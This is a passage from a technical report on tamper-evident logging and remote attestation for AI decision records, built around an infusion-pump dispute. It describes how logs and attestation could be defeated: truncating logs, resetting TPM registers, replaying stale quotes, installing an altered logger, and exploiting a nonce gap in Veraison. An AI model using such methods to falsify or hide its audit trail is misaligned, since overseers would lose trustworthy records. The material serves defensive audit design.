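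The certificate matters because the draft PC profile allows a TPM to be implemented in hardware, firmware or software. A software emulator calculates the same register values and produces quotes in the same form, but whoever runs it can change its memory. *TPM-Attest* (Gedela and Yaswanth, 2026) tested this case with a system that checks a Linux player's computer before letting it join an online game. The server required a manufacturer's certificate and rejected all 100 sessions that used an emulator. Since an emulator has no such certificate, this result shows that the server applied the rule. The test did not measure how well a chip resists attempts to extract its keys.

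### Which changes each design can detect

Many logs for AI systems have a hash chain but no TPM, and two recent papers acknowledge the limits of such a chain. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) presents software that screens AI-written plans for editing human genomes and allows each plan, refuses it or flags it for review. In the current release, the same administrator controls the log and its verifier, and can cut the log short or, as with *aiAuthZ*, rewrite it and recompute the chain. Ali and colleagues therefore claim protection against accidents and against intruders without administrator rights, but not against the administrator.

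*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a filter that limits what an AI assistant may see, store and repeat during a screen-sharing session. The routine that checks its log detects changed or reordered entries among those that remain, but it accepts a log with the last entries missing, or even an empty one. The paper does not claim that the log is secure against an attacker who controls the servers.

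Both designs have trouble detecting records deleted from the end of the log, because the remaining records still form a valid chain. If the hospital deletes record 5, the verifier sees a valid chain of records 1 to 4 and no sign that a supervisor ever stopped the system. To detect the deletion, the verifier needs the latest digest from another source. Ali and colleagues let the verifier supply that digest and the number of entries, but they leave the deployer to keep both outside the system.

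The table compares three designs when an attacker has full control of the log files but cannot change the separately kept digest. The TPM column assumes that software cannot reset the register, the machine has not restarted since record 1, and the quote is fresh.

| Attack | Plain hash chain | Chain with a separately kept latest digest | Chain in a TPM register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | Only if the attacker leaves the later links uncorrected | Yes, up to the last kept digest | Yes |
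| Reorder records | Only if the attacker leaves the links uncorrected | Yes, up to the last kept digest | Yes |
| Delete from the middle | Only if the attacker leaves the later links uncorrected | Yes, up to the last kept digest | Yes |
| Cut off the end | No | Only if the kept digest covers the deleted records | Yes |
| Replace the whole log | No | Yes | Yes |

A separately kept digest protects only the records written before it was stored. If an outsider receives the latest digest every night at midnight, the hospital has until the following midnight to rewrite the five records from 02:14 on. The TPM register has no such gap, because the chip updates it with every record and needs no network connection.

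But the quote must be fresh. A quote made between records 4 and 5 would match a log without record 5, so the verifier checks that the quote contains the nonce.

There is some experimental evidence that missing log endings can be detected. Gedela and Yaswanth cut entries from the Linux program log in 100 sessions and duplicated entries in another 100, and their server rejected every session. Because the server also checked a tree of digests built over the log, the tests don't isolate the TPM register's contribution.

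In the tests, a standard hash tree gave the same final digest for the entries A, B, C as for A, B, C, C. Gedela and Yaswanth avoided this by hashing each entry's position along with its content. A TPM register doesn't have this problem, because extending it with C a second time changes its value again.

None of the designs in the table stops the hospital from adding a false record at the end. A week after the dispute began, the hospital could write a sixth record, date it 02:14:30 on the night in question, and extend the register with it. The replay would succeed. But the record would come after record 5, and anyone with a quote taken before the addition could show that the log did not yet contain it.

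### Choosing a register

Extending is the only way to change some of the 24 registers, though TianoCore's guide describes it as the only way to change any of them. The draft PC profile from the Trusted Computing Group specifies which registers software can reset and which parts of the computer may extend them.

The profile defines these permissions by locality. Each locality is a separate address range for sending commands to the chip. An ordinary operating system uses locality 0. Localities 1 and 2 are for an operating system that the processor has started through a dynamic launch, which sets up a freshly measured environment without restarting the computer. The processor itself uses locality 4 for that launch. Locality 3 is for optional auxiliary components.

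| Registers | Reset without a restart | Localities that may extend them |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No | All |
| 16 (debugging) | By a software command from localities 0–3 | All |
| 17 and 18 | Only by a dynamic launch | 2–4 |
| 19 | Only by a dynamic launch | 2 and 3 |
| 20 | By a dynamic launch, or a command from localities 2 and 3 | 1–3 |
| 21 and 22 | By a dynamic launch, or a command from localities 2 and 3 | 2 |
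| 23 (application-specific) | By a software command from localities 0–3 | All |

The profile sets register 23 aside for applications, but if it held the decision log, the hospital could reset it at any time, feed in the edited log from the beginning and request a new quote. The chip would sign 4949, and the replay would match. Register 16 has the same weakness. A resettable register can't protect an audit chain by itself, although it could hold a temporary chain whose results the logger regularly copies into a register without a reset command.

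Registers 17 to 22 are closed to ordinary programs, which helps protect a log, but the freshly launched operating system can reset registers 20 to 22, and another dynamic launch resets all six. The chip can identify only the address range a command used, not the program that sent it, so the rest of the computer has to keep programs out of ranges they should not use.

This leaves registers 0 to 15. The computer's firmware uses 0 to 7, and the operating system may use 8 to 15.

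### Sharing a register with other programs

Registers 0 to 15 are open to every locality. The draft profile requires every register to have an empty password, and any attempt to set a password must return an error. According to the profile, the registers used at start-up have no authorisation because PCs have to start quickly. The hospital therefore cannot use the chip's own controls to reserve any of registers 0 to 15 for the logger.

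A hostile program can't remove a record from the register, but it can send the chip a random digest, and an unaltered log will then fail the replay. The operating system can limit which programs access the TPM, but the administrator controls those limits. An operator caught with an edited log could blame the mismatch on a stray program, and the verifier might be unable to disprove that claim.

Legitimate programs can also complicate verification by extending the same register. If a system service extends it between records 2 and 3, the verifier needs the service's digest and its place in the sequence. If the service and the decision logger keep separate logs, neither log shows how their entries interleaved. A verifier could try all 56 ways to interleave five decision records with three service digests, but this would be impossible with thousands of records. The two programs would have to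 send their digests through a common logger that records the combined order.

Few registers are free. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists which Linux components use which registers so that developers can avoid conflicts, but it does not reserve registers. According to its documentation, systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux machines, records measurements in registers 5, 11, 12, 13 and 15. IMA uses register 10, and in Gedela and Yaswanth's system, changing the kernel alters register 9. Of the operating system's eight registers, only 8 and 14 remain, and some boot loaders use those.

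A register that is unused today may later be used by another service. Lacko and Švenda recorded the commands that Linux systems sent to virtual TPMs, covering systemd versions 245 to 258, released between 2020 and 2025. They found wide differences between systems and undocumented changes in behaviour. Some services made inconsistent measurements, which prevented reliable remote checks. If the pump's logger shared a register with such a service, a routine update could cause an unaltered log to fail verification.

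An extend index can get around the shortage. It is a separate storage slot in the TPM's permanent memory that works like a register and changes only through its own extend command. The operator can protect the slot with a password that only the logger has. But the hospital, as the owner of the TPM, can normally delete the slot, create it again and feed in the edited log. An outsider would need an earlier signed value to notice. The quote command doesn't cover these slots either, so the verifier has to get a signed value in another way.

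### The TPM's audit of its own commands

In the TPM specifications, "audit" means recording the commands the chip has carried out and its responses, which is narrower than logging AI decisions. The chip can keep a running digest of these, while the computer stores the full list. An auditor replays the list and compares the result with the chip's signed digest, much as a verifier does with the pump log.

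A command audit covers every use of the selected commands, whichever program sent them. A session audit covers the commands marked for audit within one session with the chip. TPM manufacturers may leave the command audit out of a chip for PCs, but they must include the session audit.

The list contains nothing about pumps or physicians. If the hospital audited the extend command, the entry for record 3 would show only that some program had submitted the digest 7356 and that the chip had accepted it. An investigator would still need the decision log to learn that 7356 stands for a physician's override. The audit also leaves out failed commands, but a log of safety decisions needs to include the attempts that the software refused.

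The two kinds of audit can still work together. A logger that uses an extend index can read the index within an audited session and have the chip sign the digest of that exchange. The verifier then has the signed value that the quote command cannot provide. Some TPMs also have a command that signs the contents of an index directly.

A command audit could also help an operator that signs each decision record with a key held in the TPM. Auditing the signing command would give the operator a list of everything the chip had signed. If the hospital later left a signed record out of the decision log, an auditor with the list could find a signature with no matching record.

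## Handling high volume, crashes and restarts

So far the logger has sent each record's digest to the chip separately, and the server has stayed on from record 1 to record 5. That works for one pump at night, but a server that supervises many AI agents may log hundreds of decisions a second, and every server eventually restarts.

### How fast a TPM works

In *Significant delays when secureboot is enabled since 6.10*, a message to other Linux developers, Sassu (2024) timed the extend command on an Infineon SLB9670, a chip that a reply in the same thread called "reasonably modern and common". Parno, Lorch and colleagues (2011), in *Memoir*, measured the permanent memory of TPMs from the generation before TPM 2.0. Counters and extend indices use this kind of memory.

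| Operation | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Extend a register | 6.4 ms | Sassu |
| Extend a register in an authenticated session | 151 ms | Sassu |
| Read permanent memory | 9.8–14.8 ms | Parno and colleagues |
| Write permanent memory | 33.9–82.4 ms | Parno and colleagues |

An authenticated session lets the computer and the chip detect commands altered on the wires between them. Setting up the session took 127 of the 151 milliseconds, and another developer in the exchange, James Bottomley, estimated that reusing a saved session would cut the total to 61. These figures come from one trace of one chip, and Bottomley asked for results from a variety of TPMs. Microsoft's *TPM Extend Operation Performance* describes a certification test for computers of the Windows 8 period, which a TPM passes only if it extends a register in under 20 milliseconds. That limit is a cautious planning figure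 for a plain extend, but not for an authenticated one.

Counters were slower still. The specification for the older chips required them to support only one counter increment every five seconds.

For a quote, the chip must also compute a signature. Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024) studied 78 versions of TPM firmware in *TPMScan*, using a test that generates thousands of keys and signatures. The test typically took tens of minutes on TPMs that run in the main processor's firmware, and up to ten hours on separate chips. Those totals don't give the time for one quote, so operators should measure it on their own chips. Quotes are needed only when a verifier requests them, but the chip handles one command at a time, so new records must wait while it signs.

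### Batching with a Merkle tree

If each TPM operation takes 20 milliseconds, the chip can perform 50 a second. For an AI system that makes 500 decisions a second, each operation then has to cover at least 10 records. At Sassu's 6.4 milliseconds, batches of 4 would be enough, while at 151 milliseconds each batch would need at least 76. In practice batches have to be larger, because at 20 milliseconds, for example, batches of exactly 10 would keep the chip constantly busy and leave no time for quotes.

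A Merkle tree reduces a batch to one digest:

1. The logger hashes each record.
2. It joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats step 2 with the new digests until only one remains, the root.
4. It extends the register with the root.

For a batch of 1,024 records, the logger reaches the root after ten rounds of pairing. At 500 decisions a second, the batch takes about two seconds to fill, and the chip needs only 20 milliseconds to process it.

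The tree lets a verifier check a single record with much less data than if the logger hashed all 1,024 digests as one long list, though the list would save as much chip time. To check one override in the list, a verifier would need the other 1,023 digests, about 32 kilobytes. The tree reduces this to the neighbouring digest at each of the ten levels, plus the record's position. The verifier hashes the record, joins the result to the first neighbour, hashes again, and continues up to the root. The ten 32-byte digests form a 320-byte inclusion proof, which the hospital could use to show that record 3 was in the batch without handing over other patients' records. The verifier still needs the list of roots to replay the register.

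Until the root reaches the chip, the records in a batch have no more protection than an ordinary file. The first record in a batch of 1,024 waits about two seconds. If the server crashes in that time, any records held only in memory are lost. An intruder who takes over the server can change or delete waiting records, and the logger will compute the root from what is left. Two seconds is long enough for this, since *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites an attack that can tamper with a log within hundreds of milliseconds of starting. The delay matters less if the hospital is the forger, because it wants to change the log a week later.

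On a quiet ward that produces one record a minute, a batch of 1,024 would take 17 hours to fill. The logger therefore has to close each batch after a fixed time even if it isn't full.

### Protecting overrides before they take effect

Smaller batches shorten the wait for every record but use more of the chip's time. Ahmad and colleagues' HardLog, which logs operating system events, instead divides them into two classes and gives the most dangerous events priority.

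Critical events include starting a program or changing a user's permissions, which attackers often do to take control. HardLog delays a critical event until its record and all earlier records have reached protected storage. Other events, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately, and their records reach the storage within 15 milliseconds. In tests with programs such as Firefox and the NGINX web server, HardLog caused a mean slowdown of 6.3 per cent.

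Holding back every event would have been far too slow. Ahmad and colleagues could send about 12,000 small blocks a second over USB 3.0 when sending them one at a time, while a modern machine can produce hundreds of thousands of log entries a second. Sending the blocks in large groups increased throughput 41-fold.

An override belongs in the critical class because it removes a safeguard and the drug cannot be taken back once it has been infused. Overrides are rare compared with routine decisions, so handling them this way adds little delay overall. When the physician confirms the override, the logger would close the current batch early, extend the register with its root, and only then release the permit. Record 2, the block that she replaced, would be in the same batch or an earlier one, so it would have the same protection. On the assumed chip this takes 20 milliseconds, or 40 if the chip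 is busy, which she would not notice. For the supervisor's stop in record 5, the pump should stop immediately, even if the chip has failed, and the logger should record the stop afterwards.

HardLog keeps its log on a separate audit device instead of using a TPM. Ahmad and colleagues built the device from a small commercial computer board and connected it by USB. It stores the whole log and lets the monitored computer only add to it, so an intruder can't delete the records, whereas a TPM could only reveal the deletion. The 15 milliseconds and the 6.3 per cent show that the two-class approach is practical, but they don't show how fast it would run with a TPM. The device also lets an authenticated administrator discard old logs remotely, so it would not protect the physician if the hospital wanted to remove records.

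### Custos and Nitro

In *CUSTOS*, Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues (2020) ruled out the TPM as too slow for operating-system logs. Their system, Custos, uses Intel SGX, a processor feature that creates areas of memory, called enclaves, that even an administrator cannot read. The enclave hashes each record as it arrives and signs the result only when an auditor asks for it, much as a TPM separates extends from quotes. Custos is faster because the hashing runs on the main processor.

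Custos protected up to 1,086,956 events a second, about 860 times as many as an earlier system that also relied on trusted hardware, which protected at most 1,266 on the same machine. On intensive workloads, Custos added 2 to 7 per cent to the running time of unprotected logging. Computers running Custos can also audit one another at random. Paccagnella and colleagues tested this on a network of 100 machines, but in the pump case the hospital would own all the machines.

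*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a logger that needs no special hardware. It runs inside the Linux kernel through eBPF, a facility for loading small, checked programs without rebuilding the kernel. For each record, Nitro computes a keyed hash, which only someone with the secret key can produce, and then overwrites the key, as Schneier and Kelsey's machine does. Each processor core has its own key, so the cores don't wait for one another. On a machine with 36 logical cores, Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing loggers in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better in more realistic ones.

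Nitro lost almost no records, while the other loggers lost between 31 and 98 per cent under the same conditions. The chain reveals these losses only if the software numbers each event before queuing it.

Nitro assumes an uncompromised machine that an intruder later takes over, so, like Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, it does not protect against a hospital that kept the first key. Custos is closer to a TPM in this respect, because its signing key stays inside the enclave. A TPM with batching is fast enough for 500 decisions a second. An operator would need the speed of Custos or Nitro if it also wanted to log every file and network connection its AI agents opened.

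### What survives a restart

A restart clears the registers. Quotes that the verifier collected earlier remain valid, but the verifier can no longer use the chip to check records written between the last quote and the restart. TPM 2.0 has three features that carry information across a restart.

An extend index keeps its value because it is in permanent memory, but that memory wears out. Parno and colleagues report that the memory in the chips they studied would tolerate only about 100,000 writes. The example system produces a root every two seconds, so it would reach that limit in about 56 hours if it wrote every root to the index. A practical logger would therefore extend a register with every root and copy the register's value into the index less often. If it did so once an hour and at each of 40 overrides a day, 100,000 writes would last a little over four years. Newer chips may last longer,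 so the operator should check the manufacturer's figure.

A monotonic counter reveals when someone has restored an old copy of the log. The logger increments the counter at intervals and writes each new value into a record. If the hospital replaces the log with last week's copy, the latest value in the copy is lower than the chip's. Deleting the counter doesn't hide the replacement, because a new counter starts above the highest value any counter on that chip has reached. But the counter doesn't store the contents of the records, so it can't replace the chain. Incrementing it also wears out the chip's memory.

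The chip increases the reset count automatically and includes it in every quote. *Continuous Tamper-Proof Logging Using TPM 2.0* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a count of power failures, but under the TPM 2.0 specification it rises at every full restart, planned or not. If the hospital restarted the server to feed in an edited log, the count in the next quote would be higher, but only someone who had learned the earlier count before the dispute would notice.

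### Sealing the logging key to a counter

Sinha and colleagues designed a log for company laptops that may be offline for long periods, including when they restart. For speed, their logger computes a keyed hash for each record in ordinary memory instead of using the TPM's registers. It replaces the key after each record, as Nitro does.

The current key disappears from memory when the laptop switches off. If the logger saved it to disk unencrypted, an intruder could copy it and later forge the records that followed. So before shutdown the TPM seals the key, meaning it encrypts the key and will decrypt it only while a monotonic counter has a particular value. At the next start, the logger unseals the key and increments the counter so that nobody can unseal that copy again.

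This basic version fails in a power cut, because the logger has no time to seal the key. The improved version divides the log into epochs and uses two kinds of key:

- The first key of each epoch comes from the first key of the previous one: `K_(n+1) = H(K_n || "epoch")`.
- Within an epoch, each record's key comes from the key of the record before: `k_(n,i+1) = H(k_(n,i) || "subepoch")`, where `k_(n,0) = K_n`.

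The next epoch's key does not depend on how many records the current epoch contains, so the logger can prepare it in advance. Each epoch begins as follows:

1. The chip unseals `K_n`, because the counter has the value *n*.
2. The logger computes `K_(n+1)`, has the chip seal it to the value *n* + 1, and saves it to disk.
3. The logger increments the counter to *n* + 1.
4. It begins to protect records with the keys that branch off from `K_n`.

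After a power cut, the logger unseals `K_(n+1)` and begins a new epoch. If the power fails between steps 2 and 3, the sealed key requires a counter value that the chip has not yet reached. The first attempt to unseal the key then fails, so the logger increments the counter once and tries again.

The counter increases once per epoch, so longer epochs wear it out more slowly. At 500 decisions a second, epochs of 1,000 records would use up 100,000 increments in about 56 hours, while epochs of a million records would make them last more than six years. But an intruder could delete the last records of an epoch and then cut the power, and the remaining log would look like the result of an ordinary failure. With epochs of a million records, up to 33 minutes of decisions could be lost this way. Sinha and colleagues concede that their design cannot distinguish a genuine power failure from a crash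 caused by an attacker.

Their prototype logged about 20,000 records a second when it wrote 512 records to disk at a time, and fewer than 2,000 when it wrote 16 at a time. It used a TPM simulator, so these figures measure only the software's speed, not whether a chip could keep up. At the higher speed, an epoch of 1,000 records would last about 50 milliseconds. On the chips that Parno and colleagues measured, one write to permanent memory took 34 to 82 milliseconds, not counting sealing and unsealing.

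Sinha and colleagues also proved formally that the basic version reveals any change to records written before an intruder gains control. They assume, among other things, that no other program reads the sealed key between start-up and the logger taking over, so the logger has to start early.

Like Nitro, the design does not protect against an operator that kept the first key. The verifier needs that key too, so any expert who checked the pump log could also forge it. *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017) extended the epoch design with signatures, so that an outsider can check the log without a key that could forge it. The system runs in a protected area of an ARM processor, which many small devices use, and handled 430 to 625 records a second on a development board. It is small enough for equipment like the pump, but its logs took about five times as much storage as unprotected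 ones.

### Restoring an old state

The checkpoint, the software that enforces decisions, must also keep its state across restarts. The physician's override allowed the increase once, so the checkpoint must record that the controller has used the permit. If someone restored the checkpoint's saved state from a minute earlier, the permit would be unused again. A signature check would not detect the change, because the old state would be genuine. Parno and colleagues call restoring old state in this way a rollback attack.

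Software can guard against the reuse of an old saved state by storing a counter value in each state and comparing it with the chip's counter at each start. However, if the computer crashes after incrementing the chip's counter but before saving the new state, the counter will be one step ahead of every state on the disk. The software will then not run, and there is no legitimate way to repair it.

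Memoir solves the problem by storing in the TPM a digest of every request the software has handled. The saved state includes the same digest. For each new request, the procedure is as follows:

1. Ordinary software saves the current state and the new request to disk.
2. The protected software checks that the state's digest matches the chip's.
3. It hashes the digest together with the new request and stores the result in the chip.
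4. It carries out the request and returns the answer with a new state.

If the computer crashes after step 3, the chip's digest is one request ahead of the saved state. The protected software accepts the old state only with the same request, since any other would give a different digest. The software must also be deterministic, so that the same state and request always give the same answer. An attacker who forces a crash can therefore only repeat what has already happened. This is safe for software, but repeating a command to a pump could do harm if the command is "give one extra dose" rather than "set the rate to 6".

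In tests on real hardware, Memoir added 76 milliseconds to each request, which limits it to about 13 requests a second. A second version saves 17 of those milliseconds by keeping the digest in a register while the computer runs. It writes to permanent memory only twice per start, which Parno and colleagues estimate would make the memory last more than 136 years. But this version needs a backup power supply, because a sudden power cut would clear the register before the software could copy its value.

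### Why a crash can look like tampering

A logger has to save each record to disk and send its digest to the chip, and a crash can happen between the two. Suppose the logger writes every digest to an extend index. If it updates the chip first and the server loses power before the fourth record is saved, the index covers four records but the disk holds only three. A verifier would see the same mismatch if the hospital had deleted record 4. If the logger saves to disk first, the disk may hold a record that the index does not cover, which looks like a record added later.

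Ahmad and colleagues point out that many tamper-evident logs raise false alarms after ordinary crashes for reasons like this, and that administrators already receive too many false security alerts. HardLog avoids these false alarms because its device stores the records themselves.

A TPM logger can reduce false alarms by saving each record to disk before extending the index with it. After a restart, it can extend the index with any saved records that had not yet reached it, then log the restart and the reset count. The verifier can then accept a limited number of late records at each restart and treat any beyond that as suspicious.

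That limit depends on how often the logger writes to the index. If it writes once an hour to reduce wear on the chip's memory, a power cut can clear the register that was the only protection for up to an hour of records. Someone could then edit those records without detection before restarting the server, unless an outsider already held a quote that covered them. Writing to the index at every override would protect all records up to the latest override.

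The logger should record each clean shutdown. In Sinha and colleagues' improved version, it writes a special entry before shutting down, so a start without one before it points to a power failure. They also suggest adding fast memory to the TPM that would save its contents when the power fails, so an attacker would gain less by cutting the power. A hospital can get part of this benefit from a backup battery that gives the logger time to shut down properly, which would make sudden stops rare enough to investigate individually.

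### When a decision is safely recorded

When a program saves a record, the operating system usually holds the data in memory before writing it to disk, and a power cut before the write finishes erases it. A program can prevent this loss by telling the operating system to synchronise, which means finishing the write before the program continues. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured the overhead of synchronising with RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a prototype that checks AI requests against a policy. For each decision, the prototype gives the caller a signed receipt showing whether synchronisation had finished.

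The tests ran on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four threads, each handling one request at a time.

| What happens before the answer | Median delay | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, not synchronised | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Record synchronised, data only | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Record fully synchronised | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Most of the 16 milliseconds was spent in a queue. To keep all records in one order, the prototype writes them one at a time, so extra threads only lengthen the queue. The delay was about 4 milliseconds with one thread and 32 with eight, while throughput stayed near 243 decisions a second. Even without a TPM, this computer could not synchronise 500 decisions a second to disk one by one. It would have to write at least three at a time. The disk can therefore limit a log as much as the TPM does. Computing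 the Merkle tree takes very little time by comparison. The prototype built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds and checked an inclusion proof in about 4 microseconds.

After a crash, the prototype removes an incomplete record from the end of the log, but it won't open the log if a complete record is damaged or a record number is missing. If a caller repeats a request because no answer arrived, the prototype returns the original decision without creating a second record. Reading and checking 100,000 records after a restart took about one second.

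Beshane tested one simple policy on one computer, and the delays may differ on other disks. Beshane also acknowledges that the released software for an earlier version of RuntimeGuard-AI did not reproduce its claimed performance. For the new version, Beshane set the main test condition in advance and recorded digests of the source code and results.

A receipt marked as durable means the record should survive a crash, but the operator may still be able to change it later, and Beshane explicitly excludes attacks that restore an older valid log. For an override, a logger with a TPM should therefore wait for both the disk and the chip. With 4 milliseconds for the disk and the assumed 20 for the chip, the pump would start about 24 milliseconds after the physician confirmed. If her terminal kept the receipt, she could later challenge a log that was missing record 3.

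## How an outsider checks the log and the machine that wrote it

Suppose the three parties ask an independent expert to check the pump log a week after the dispute. The expert must assume that the hospital's administrator may have changed anything on the server's disk. The server has stayed on since record 1, so the chip's register still covers all five records.

### The checks in order

As the verifier, the expert would work through six steps:

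1. Obtain the records and a quote. The expert sends the hospital a nonce. The hospital returns the full text of the records, a quote made with that nonce, the separate register values, and lists of the software that the server has loaded since it started.
2. Check the chip's certificate and signature. The expert checks the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the attestation key belongs to that chip, and uses the key to check the signature on the quote.
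3. Check the nonce. If the quote contains any other value, it may be an old one.
4. Replay the records. The expert computes each record's digest from its text and repeats the chip's calculation.
5. Compare the registers. The expert confirms that the separate register values hash to the digest in the quote, then compares the decision log's register with the replay. In the worked example, both should be 2870.
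6. Compare the start-up and logger measurements with approved values. The expert replays the software lists in the same way and looks up each digest in a list of approved programs.

A replay that ends at 2870 proves nothing if the hospital made up the register value, so the expert has to check the signature first. A failed check can have an innocent cause. If a network fault caused a wrong nonce, the expert can send another and the chip can make a new quote. A failed replay is more serious because trying again will not make the log match the register.

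### The roles in RFC 9334

The internet's main technical standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), published a common vocabulary for such checks in *RFC 9334* (2023). The document describes remote attestation, in which a computer gives outsiders signed evidence about its own state. It defines seven roles, five of which are shown in the table. The other two belong to the people who set the rules that the verifier and the relying party apply.

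| Role | Task | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The hospital's server with its TPM |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference-value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The supplier of the logging software |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | The independent expert |
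| Relying party | Acts on the result | A court or an insurer |

The operator's own software both writes an ordinary log and attests to its accuracy. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares such a log to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder is more credible because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

Separating the roles helps only if independent parties fill them. A hospital that supplied the approved measurements could approve an altered logger. The pump's manufacturer is also a party to the dispute, and it might supply the logging software. The supplier could avoid this problem by giving the approved measurements to a third party before the system goes into use. The verifier can be a commercial service such as Intel's Trust Authority, which checks physical and virtual TPMs, including the software lists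 that Linux produces.

### Checking which logger was running

The first five checks show only that the records match what some program sent to the chip. Before the night in question, the hospital could have installed an altered logger that holds back records of pump changes until after the next override. The log would then contradict the physician's true account and still pass those checks.

The sixth check addresses this with two kinds of measurement. One is measured boot, in which each piece of start-up code measures the next until the kernel, the core of the operating system, takes over. No earlier code measures the first piece, so the verifier has to trust the computer's manufacturer for that piece.

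Linux can continue the chain with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). When a program is about to run, the kernel does the following:

1. It hashes the program's file.
2. It adds the file's name and digest to a list.
3. It extends register 10 with a digest of that entry.
4. It lets the program run.

The altered logger cannot remove its own digest from the register, because the kernel extends the register with that digest before the logger starts. The hospital could edit the list before the expert receives it, but replaying the edited list would not produce the value in the register.

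The expert has to check every entry in IMA's list, not just the logger's, because any program with access to the TPM can extend an ordinary register, and IMA does not record which program sent which digest to the chip. An unknown program on the list could have written some of the decision records.

A configurable policy determines which files IMA hashes. The expert therefore has to confirm that the policy covered the logger and its settings, because an approved logger could still be set not to record blocked actions. Routine updates also change the digests, and until the supplier publishes the new ones, an untampered server will fail the sixth check.

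IMA measures a file when the computer loads it. If an intruder later alters the running logger in memory, the file and its digest stay the same. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from an American non-profit research organisation, therefore separates evidence about the platform, the software image and the running software's behaviour. Methods for the last kind are the least developed. MITRE's announcement of the draft, *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, describes continuous checks of running software as "largely undefined".

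### Measuring the model

The computer can measure an AI model in the same way, by hashing the file that holds the model's learned numbers and extending a register with the digest before loading the model. Record 1 names controller 3.2 as the source of the proposal, but that is only text the logger wrote. A measurement lets the expert compare the model on the server with the version the manufacturer tested. If the hospital had installed a cheaper model under the same name, the digest would differ. Sokolov notes that not all operators measure their models today.

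A matching digest shows that the server loaded the approved file, but not that the model in that file produced a particular proposal, since the server may have loaded several models or passed the request to another computer.

The expert may not be able to settle this by running the model again on the recorded inputs, because many AI models choose their outputs partly at random. A model that proposed 6 millilitres that night might propose 5 the next time, and the different result wouldn't show that record 1 was false. A quote can tie the recorded proposal to the measured state of the machine, but according to Sokolov, it cannot show that the proposal was the only output the model could have given.

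To make the result repeatable, the logger would also have to record the random number generator's state when the model began its output and the settings that control the random choice. Even then, the rerun would need the same numerical software and hardware behaviour, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can change the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may not use the same order each time.

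### Sokolov's experiment

Sokolov tested how to tie a record of an AI agent's action to the state of the machine. The record, called an action evidence package, contains the action, the person or rule that authorised it, the inputs and the outcome. The test ran on one workstation with swtpm, a software emulator of a TPM, and had five steps:

1. A script simulated a measured boot by extending registers 0 to 3. The digest in register 3 stood in for the measurement of a model.
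2. The script created an artificial record of an authorised action.
3. It combined the digest of the record's outcome with a fresh nonce and put both into the quote's qualifying data, the field that normally carries the nonce alone.
4. The emulator signed the quote.
5. A small checking program checked the signature and the qualifying data and compared the registers with a known good state.

Sokolov ran one good case and three with something wrong:

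| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Good state and fresh nonce | Attested |
| Different digest in place of the model's measurement | Contested: valid signature, but the registers did not match |
| Old quote presented in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected |

Sokolov combines a verdict about the platform ("attested", "contested" or "expired") with a separate verdict about authorisation ("authorised", "unauthorised" or "indeterminate"), giving nine possible pairs. The most revealing pair is an authorised action on a contested platform. In the pump case, record 3 would name a physician with the right authority, but the server would have been running a model that nobody had approved. An auditor who read only the log would find nothing wrong. The checking program rejects a forged outcome before giving it either verdict.

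The experiment shows that the parts of the protocol fit together, but, as Sokolov states, it proves nothing about real hardware. The checking program did not examine a manufacturer's certificate or produce results in a standard format. The record was artificial, and because it was authorised by design, the test covered only three of the nine pairs. The test used no actual model file, and its "expired" case covered only a replayed quote, not a lapsed certificate or key. Sokolov also calls the match between these verdicts and the IETF's draft vocabulary provisional.

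The forged-outcome test also covers only someone who keeps a genuine quote and swaps the record. An operator who still controls the server could request a second quote with the false outcome and the same nonce. The chip would sign it, because software supplies the qualifying data. To prevent this, the verifier would have to accept only one quote per nonce and set a short deadline for receiving it.

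This method also needs a new quote for every action, which would be practical for overrides but not for hundreds of routine decisions a second. Each quote ties one outcome to one state of the machine, so an outsider still needs the log's own chain to check the order of the records.

### The missing nonce check in Veraison

Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, replaced the small checking program with Veraison, an open-source verifier that follows the IETF's architecture. Veraison issues a nonce, receives a quote and returns a signed result. Its ratings come from another IETF draft, *Attestation Results* (2026), which defines trustworthiness levels including "affirming" and "contraindicated".

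The TPM was again an emulator, but the script now extended register 4 with the digest of the action's outcome and used the qualifying data for the nonce. Veraison rated the good quote "affirming". It rated two others "contraindicated": a quote with a different outcome, and one in which Sokolov had changed one byte of the signed data. For these cases, the results broadly confirmed the earlier match between "attested" and "affirming" and between "contested" and "contraindicated".

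In this test, Sokolov gave Veraison a reference value that already included the correct outcome. No such value exists for a real override, because nobody knows beforehand what the physician will decide. A real system would have to replay the decision log and give the result to Veraison, or check that register separately.

Sokolov could not reproduce the "expired" verdict. When an old quote arrived in answer to a new nonce, Veraison still rated it affirming. Veraison handles each type of evidence with a separate module, called a scheme, and leaves the nonce check to that module. The TPM scheme in the test, tpm-enacttrust, checked the signature and the registers but never compared the nonces. Another part of Veraison copied the new nonce into the signed result, so a reader could easily assume that Veraison had checked it.

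The hospital could exploit this gap by deleting record 5 and presenting a quote from before the supervisor's stop. A quote saved before someone replaced the logger would likewise hide the replacement.

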